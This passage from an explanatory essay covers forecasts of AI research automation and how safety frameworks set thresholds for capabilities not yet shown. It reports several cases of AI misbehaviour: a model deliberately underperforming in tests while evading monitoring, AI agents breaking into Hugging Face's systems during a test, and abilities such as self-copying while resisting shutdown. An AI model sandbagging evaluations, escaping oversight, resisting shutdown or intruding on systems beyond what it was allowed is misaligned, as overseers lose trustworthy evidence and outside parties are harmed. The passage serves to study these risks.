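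METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its mind several times during the study. It also found that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil doubt that the feedback will produce an intelligence explosion. In Patel's interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, Besiroglu compares the term to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance. On this view, even with cheap research labour, progress will soon be limited by something else, such as chips, data or real-world experience. They still expect explosive economic growth eventually, with human-level AI arriving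 in 2045 or later. A large acceleration at fixed compute would be strong evidence against their view.

### Is an ingredient missing?

Other critics think the chain will fail because today's systems lack an ability that scaling won't provide. Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted that interview, argued in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025) that the missing ability is learning on the job. He compares correcting a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes about what went wrong. He argues that no student would learn to play this way, however good the notes were.

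Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar complaint in October 2025 and put capable general agents about a decade away. Drawing on his years working on self-driving cars at Tesla, he added that each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. An impressive demonstration may therefore come early in a project.

This case is strongest for work that depends on local knowledge, and it fits the low success rate of OpenAI's agents on inference code. It is weaker for AI research, because every few months an AI company can train its next model on records of its own experiments. This is slower and more expensive than the way a new employee learns, but it may be enough for the first steps of the chain.

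Automated researchers might discover the missing method themselves, and some people argue that they would. But a forecast of automated researchers can't rely on that discovery if building them requires the method.

A firm could test Patel's claim by giving an agent several hundred tasks in a row, with the feedback a new employee would get, and then comparing it on the last 50 with fresh copies that had only the written instructions. If the experienced agent did much better, and its lead kept growing with more weeks of work, the ingredient Patel describes would no longer be missing. If its lead stopped growing after the first few days, that would suggest the agent was only collecting notes.

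Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that a system trained mainly to predict text doesn't learn how the physical world behaves, so it can't plan by working out what its actions would cause. He wants developers to train systems on video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next in abstract terms, ignoring unpredictable details.

Robots' slow progress in homes is consistent with LeCun's view. A robot that ran on a scaled-up language model and reliably did unfamiliar chores in houses it had never seen would be strong evidence against his view. Success at software would not be evidence against it, so his argument is only a limited objection to *AI 2027*, whose first steps take place entirely inside computers. LeCun could be right about the physical world, and the scenario could still get as far as an automated AI researcher.

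### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most developed alternative to these scenarios in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, over decades. They distinguish inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, each of which has its own limits on how fast it can happen. A hospital can't adopt a system faster than it can test it, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, however quickly the underlying model improves.

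*AI as Normal Technology* applies the same reasoning to capabilities. Organisations can learn much of what they need to know only by acting in the world and seeing what happens, and in areas such as driving or medicine, those trials are slow because errors hurt people. High benchmark scores don't remove this limit. A *normal technology* forecaster would therefore expect the gap between benchmarks and real work that OpenAI's and Google's records show, and would expect it to be largest where success is hardest to check.

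Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people already use chatbots widely in medicine, law and programming, often before their institutions have approved them. This is good evidence that individuals adopt AI quickly, but weaker evidence about organisations, since a doctor who consults a chatbot has changed much less than a hospital that lets one prescribe.

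Slow adoption elsewhere also can't stop a chain that runs inside a single AI company. The company writes its own rules, can check much of its work automatically and needn't wait for customers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need the second half of their argument, about limits on capability itself, to rule out the early steps of *AI 2027*. The rapid growth of AI companies' revenue is a problem for the first half, about slow adoption, though revenue can grow quickly from a small base while most firms barely change how they work.

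The two sides later agreed, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds a system that can do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They disagree mostly about whether that system is near, and evidence should appear first in research automation. METR's study is evidence for the faster view, while the agents' failure on open research questions in the Princeton-led experiment is evidence for the slower one. Repeating both studies every six months, with the same scoring rules and without redactions, would give forecasters more information than revising the dates again.

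## How safety frameworks and laws treat capabilities not yet shown

A developer that waits for a model to show a dangerous ability may have too little time to build protections against it, but preparing for every imaginable danger would keep it from ever releasing anything. AI companies and some governments have therefore written rules for deciding which undemonstrated capabilities to plan for.

### Which capabilities the rules cover

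OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to the harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
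3. Severe: the harm would be as large as the definition requires.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it.

A capability can meet all five criteria before any model has shown it, and even if no one thinks it likely. "Plausible" here, as in Voros's classification of futures, implies nothing about probability.

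OpenAI tracks three areas of capability and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High would make a known kind of severe harm significantly more likely, and needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical could create a new kind of severe harm, and needs safeguards even during development.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
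| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

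Forecasters can compare the last row with measurements. The High threshold uses almost the same comparison as the survey in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer. The fivefold speed-up is much further away, if METR is right that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. OpenAI calls the speed-up a lagging indicator, and a company that relied on it alone would have no time left to prepare.

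OpenAI's framework can put abilities that don't meet its criteria into a separate class for research. In 2025 the class included a model carrying out a long cyberattack without human direction, copying itself while resisting shutdown, and deliberately doing badly in tests. OpenAI promised to study these abilities and set out possible responses, but gave them no High or Critical thresholds. It dropped persuasion from the framework because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm.

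Which capabilities a framework covers depends heavily on how it defines harm. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and it covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI therefore includes persuasion in this framework but excludes it from its other one, although its approach to assessing manipulation is still exploratory.

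### A duty to forecast

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, explicitly requires forecasting. Under its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, companies must define tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution and can draw on surveys and other people's forecasts, but the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

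Companies are well placed to make these estimates because they can test unreleased models. They also have a reason to choose late dates, since people may ask why they are not ready if they give an early one. Outsiders could check the estimates' accuracy if companies published them, but the Code allows companies to publish a summary of their frameworks instead of the full text. In OpenAI's summary, the descriptions of the tiers include no dates.

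Anthropic has moved away from fixed thresholds. Its earlier policies linked capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of required protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July, is organised around a roadmap of safety work and regular Risk Reports, with notes on ASLs in an appendix, so more depends on the argument Anthropic makes in each report. Anthropic introduced this approach in February with version 3.0, which it described as a voluntary framework. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), version 3.0 also dropped a pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate.

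### The margin between a test and a threshold

OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later bring out abilities that the test missed. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. The EU Code requires a safety margin that allows for incomplete tests, safeguards that may fail, and improvements after the assessment.

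None of these rules gives the margin as a number, but a forecaster can estimate one. Suppose a company measures a dangerous skill by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and tests its models every six months. If that length doubles every four months, it will be 2.8 times as long by the next test. If better tools could double it again, the company should act when a model reaches about a sixth of the threshold.

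In practice, companies have used a simpler rule, treating a threshold as crossed when they cannot rule that out. OpenAI's governance framework describes cases in which the company did this even without direct evidence. Anthropic did the same in May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. A low score on a quick test can help rule an ability out, but a high score doesn't prove that a model could cause real-world harm. Once models do well on the quick tests, companies have to decide, before slower and more realistic tests are finished, whether to treat a threshold as crossed.

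Low test scores are also becoming weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. If a model does this, OpenAI's 2025 framework recommends better testing methods or a cautious upper estimate of what it can do.

### Who makes the decision

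At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The EU Code also leaves the first judgement to the company, under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for the reviewers the company selects.

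It also matters who prepares the evidence. The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, gave the company's Preparedness team the job of forecasting risks as well as testing for them. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

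In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Six months later, it had to decide whether Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule this out. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

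OpenAI confirmed the rating 25 days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

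This is strong evidence of a new capability, but the Critical threshold refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI's announcement describes only a few, so the company had to extrapolate to others. It based the rating on all the evidence.

Later results for a related model make that extrapolation more convincing. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November that OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. By OpenAI's own count, the model also helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

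OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold in advance, but not the protections that a Critical model would need. Under the April 2025 framework, it was to halt further development of such a model until it had specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. It instead described the new protections in a series of posts and the system card, and judged them sufficient for release. Outsiders can compare Astra's results with a definition written 16 months earlier, but they have no standard from that time for judging the safeguards.

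### Comparing the two errors

A company can prepare for an ability that never arrives, or fail to prepare for one that does. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting for more proof an "evidence dilemma". On a simple calculation, preparation is worth its cost C if

p × q × r × L > C,

where p is the chance that the ability arrives, q is the chance that it then causes the harm if nobody prepares, r is the share of the harm that preparation would prevent, and L is the loss.

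Suppose preparing costs $1 billion and would prevent half of a $200 billion loss. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance that the ability arrives, multiplied by the chance that it then causes the harm, is above 1%. If the ability would have a 10% chance of causing the harm, preparing is worthwhile once the ability is more than 10% likely to arrive. If that chance is only 1%, preparing would barely break even if the ability were certain to arrive. For a loss of $1 billion, the smallest that OpenAI's governance framework mentions, the same preparation would never pay for itself, although cheaper measures might. Counting deaths as well would justify preparing at lower probabilities.

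OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covered, and that many research projects had to wait for more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may also stop users' legitimate tasks, including some that have nothing to do with security. Delaying people who are trying to fix flaws also leaves those flaws open for longer.

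However, many precautions are still useful if the capability appears later than expected. A company that isolates its test systems too early spends money sooner than necessary, but it can use the same setup for the next model. If it abandons a useful product instead, it cannot recover the lost time as easily.

OpenAI made the opposite error in July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but its monitoring did not cover all research runs in which models used tools. Afterwards it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. So too little preparation caused at least part of the summer's delay, even though the delay looks like a result of caution.

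Competition makes it harder for one developer to hold back alone. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model rated Critical if a rival had already released a similar one. Under its framework, OpenAI can relax its safeguards in response to a less careful rival only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's current policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

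### Should rules cover speculative risks?

Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's rules apply only to specific, named and measurable dangers. The least familiar abilities are the hardest to measure, so a company can put off setting limits for them by calling them speculative. The attack on Hugging Face gives this objection some support. In April 2025, OpenAI put long cyberattacks without human direction in its research class because it thought the threat was not understood well enough, and fifteen months later its agents did something very similar.

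Without the requirement to measure a danger, a strict rule could block every model indefinitely, because a developer can't show that a model lacks an ability nobody knows how to test for.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the opposite criticism in a 2024 essay, arguing that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They said there are no similar past events from which to calculate a rate, no accepted theory that gives one, and no way to check whether forecasters are good at predicting such rare events. They think governments should not impose burdensome restrictions based on these estimates, and prefer policies that would help whether the risk is large or small, such as improving software defences.

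Their argument is strongest against estimates of q, the chance that an ability leads to catastrophe. It is weaker against thresholds for the ability itself, because OpenAI could observe Astra breaking into a browser without estimating the probability of a disaster. But the tests don't show how much damage attackers would do once defenders had the same tools, and any decision about restricting access has to account for that.

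A stricter view holds that rules should wait for demonstrated harm. This is reasonable when people can repair the damage and learn from it, but it works badly for biological weapons, where the first demonstrated harm could be an epidemic. OpenAI's fifth criterion distinguishes these cases better than the word "speculative" does. When nobody can yet measure an ability, paying to develop a test is a sensible first precaution, because it costs far less than halting development and would give both sides better evidence.
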